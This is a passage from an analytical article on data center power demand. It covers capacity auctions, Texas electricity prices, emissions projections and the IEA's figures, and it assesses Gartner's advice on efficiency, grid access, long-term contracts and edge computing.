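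Because these auctions depend on forecasts, households can pay for data centers that have not been built yet or never will be. The IEA warns that PJM's forecasts may include duplicate or speculative requests. PJM has already lowered its forecast of peak demand for 2026 but raised its longer-term forecasts.

Texas has no such auction. In March 2026, traders there were buying electricity for delivery through 2030 at fairly flat prices, which suggests they expected new solar, wind and battery projects to keep up with demand. Those prices predate the audit and at least part of this year's growth in the queue, so traders' expectations may have changed.

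### Emissions

The shift to AI servers raises emissions in the near term because much of the new electricity comes from gas, which Gartner expects to be the main power source for data centers during that period. The IEA projects that gas generation for data centers will more than double to about 340 TWh in 2030. It also expects renewable generation to grow by more than 200 TWh to 360 TWh, and coal, mostly in China, to still supply about 20%.

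The IEA expects data center emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. According to Kitson's November article, the IEA's newest outlook projects that emissions will rise 70% by 2030.

On-site gas power is often dirtier than gas power from the grid. The IEA assumes that on-site turbines convert 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, while the best large gas plants convert about 60%, so an on-site turbine burns about 50% more gas than those plants for the same electricity. A company can make the same AI service much cleaner or dirtier by choosing where to run it.

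The IEA calculates that data center companies' renewable contracts cover almost half of the sector's consumption, but a solar farm under contract doesn't power a data center at night. Companies have also announced 45 GW of small nuclear reactors for data centers, but the IEA doesn't expect any to start before about 2030. Johnson warned in 2024 that utilities would keep old fossil fuel plants open in the meantime and that operators would struggle to meet their climate goals.

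### Gartner's advice

Gartner recommends that managers make their equipment more efficient, secure access to the grid, and invest in better cooling and edge computing. In 2024 it also advised them to plan for higher power costs, negotiate long-term contracts at reasonable rates, and use smaller AI models where possible.

Efficiency is the soundest of these because it helps whether or not power runs short. A site that can draw only 1 MW can run 658 kW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.52 and 735 kW at 1.36, so better cooling gives it 12% more computing without a new connection. Replacing old servers can free even more power, although the memory shortage has made this expensive for now. Liquid cooling is useful to fewer operators because most still have no racks dense enough to require it. An ordinary business with 8 kW racks has little reason to pay for it.

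Securing grid access early is good advice for a single operator, but it worsens the shortage when everyone follows it. The Texas queue is the result of developers all trying to reserve power before their rivals do. For most companies, the advice means something more modest, such as asking a landlord how much power it already has, how much it has only applied for, and whether the tenant has a right to expand.

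Long-term contracts make the most sense in places like northern Virginia, where power is short and moving would be difficult. In Texas, where traders expected fairly flat prices, a company that commits to a high rate for ten years could overpay. Shorter contracts with an option to renew may suit ordinary tenants better.

Edge computing is the weakest recommendation. It means running software close to its users, in small local sites or on their own devices, instead of in a large data center. This can ease a local power shortage and shorten delays, but small sites usually waste more electricity. Under the IEA's formula, a server at 20% utilization uses 78% more electricity for each unit of work than one at 50%. If the less-utilized server is at a small site with a PUE of 1.6 and the other is at a large site with a PUE of 1.2, the same work takes about 2.4 times as much electricity at the small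 site. Moving work to the edge is worthwhile when the large site has no power to spare or users need very fast responses, but adopting it as a general way to save electricity would probably increase electricity use.
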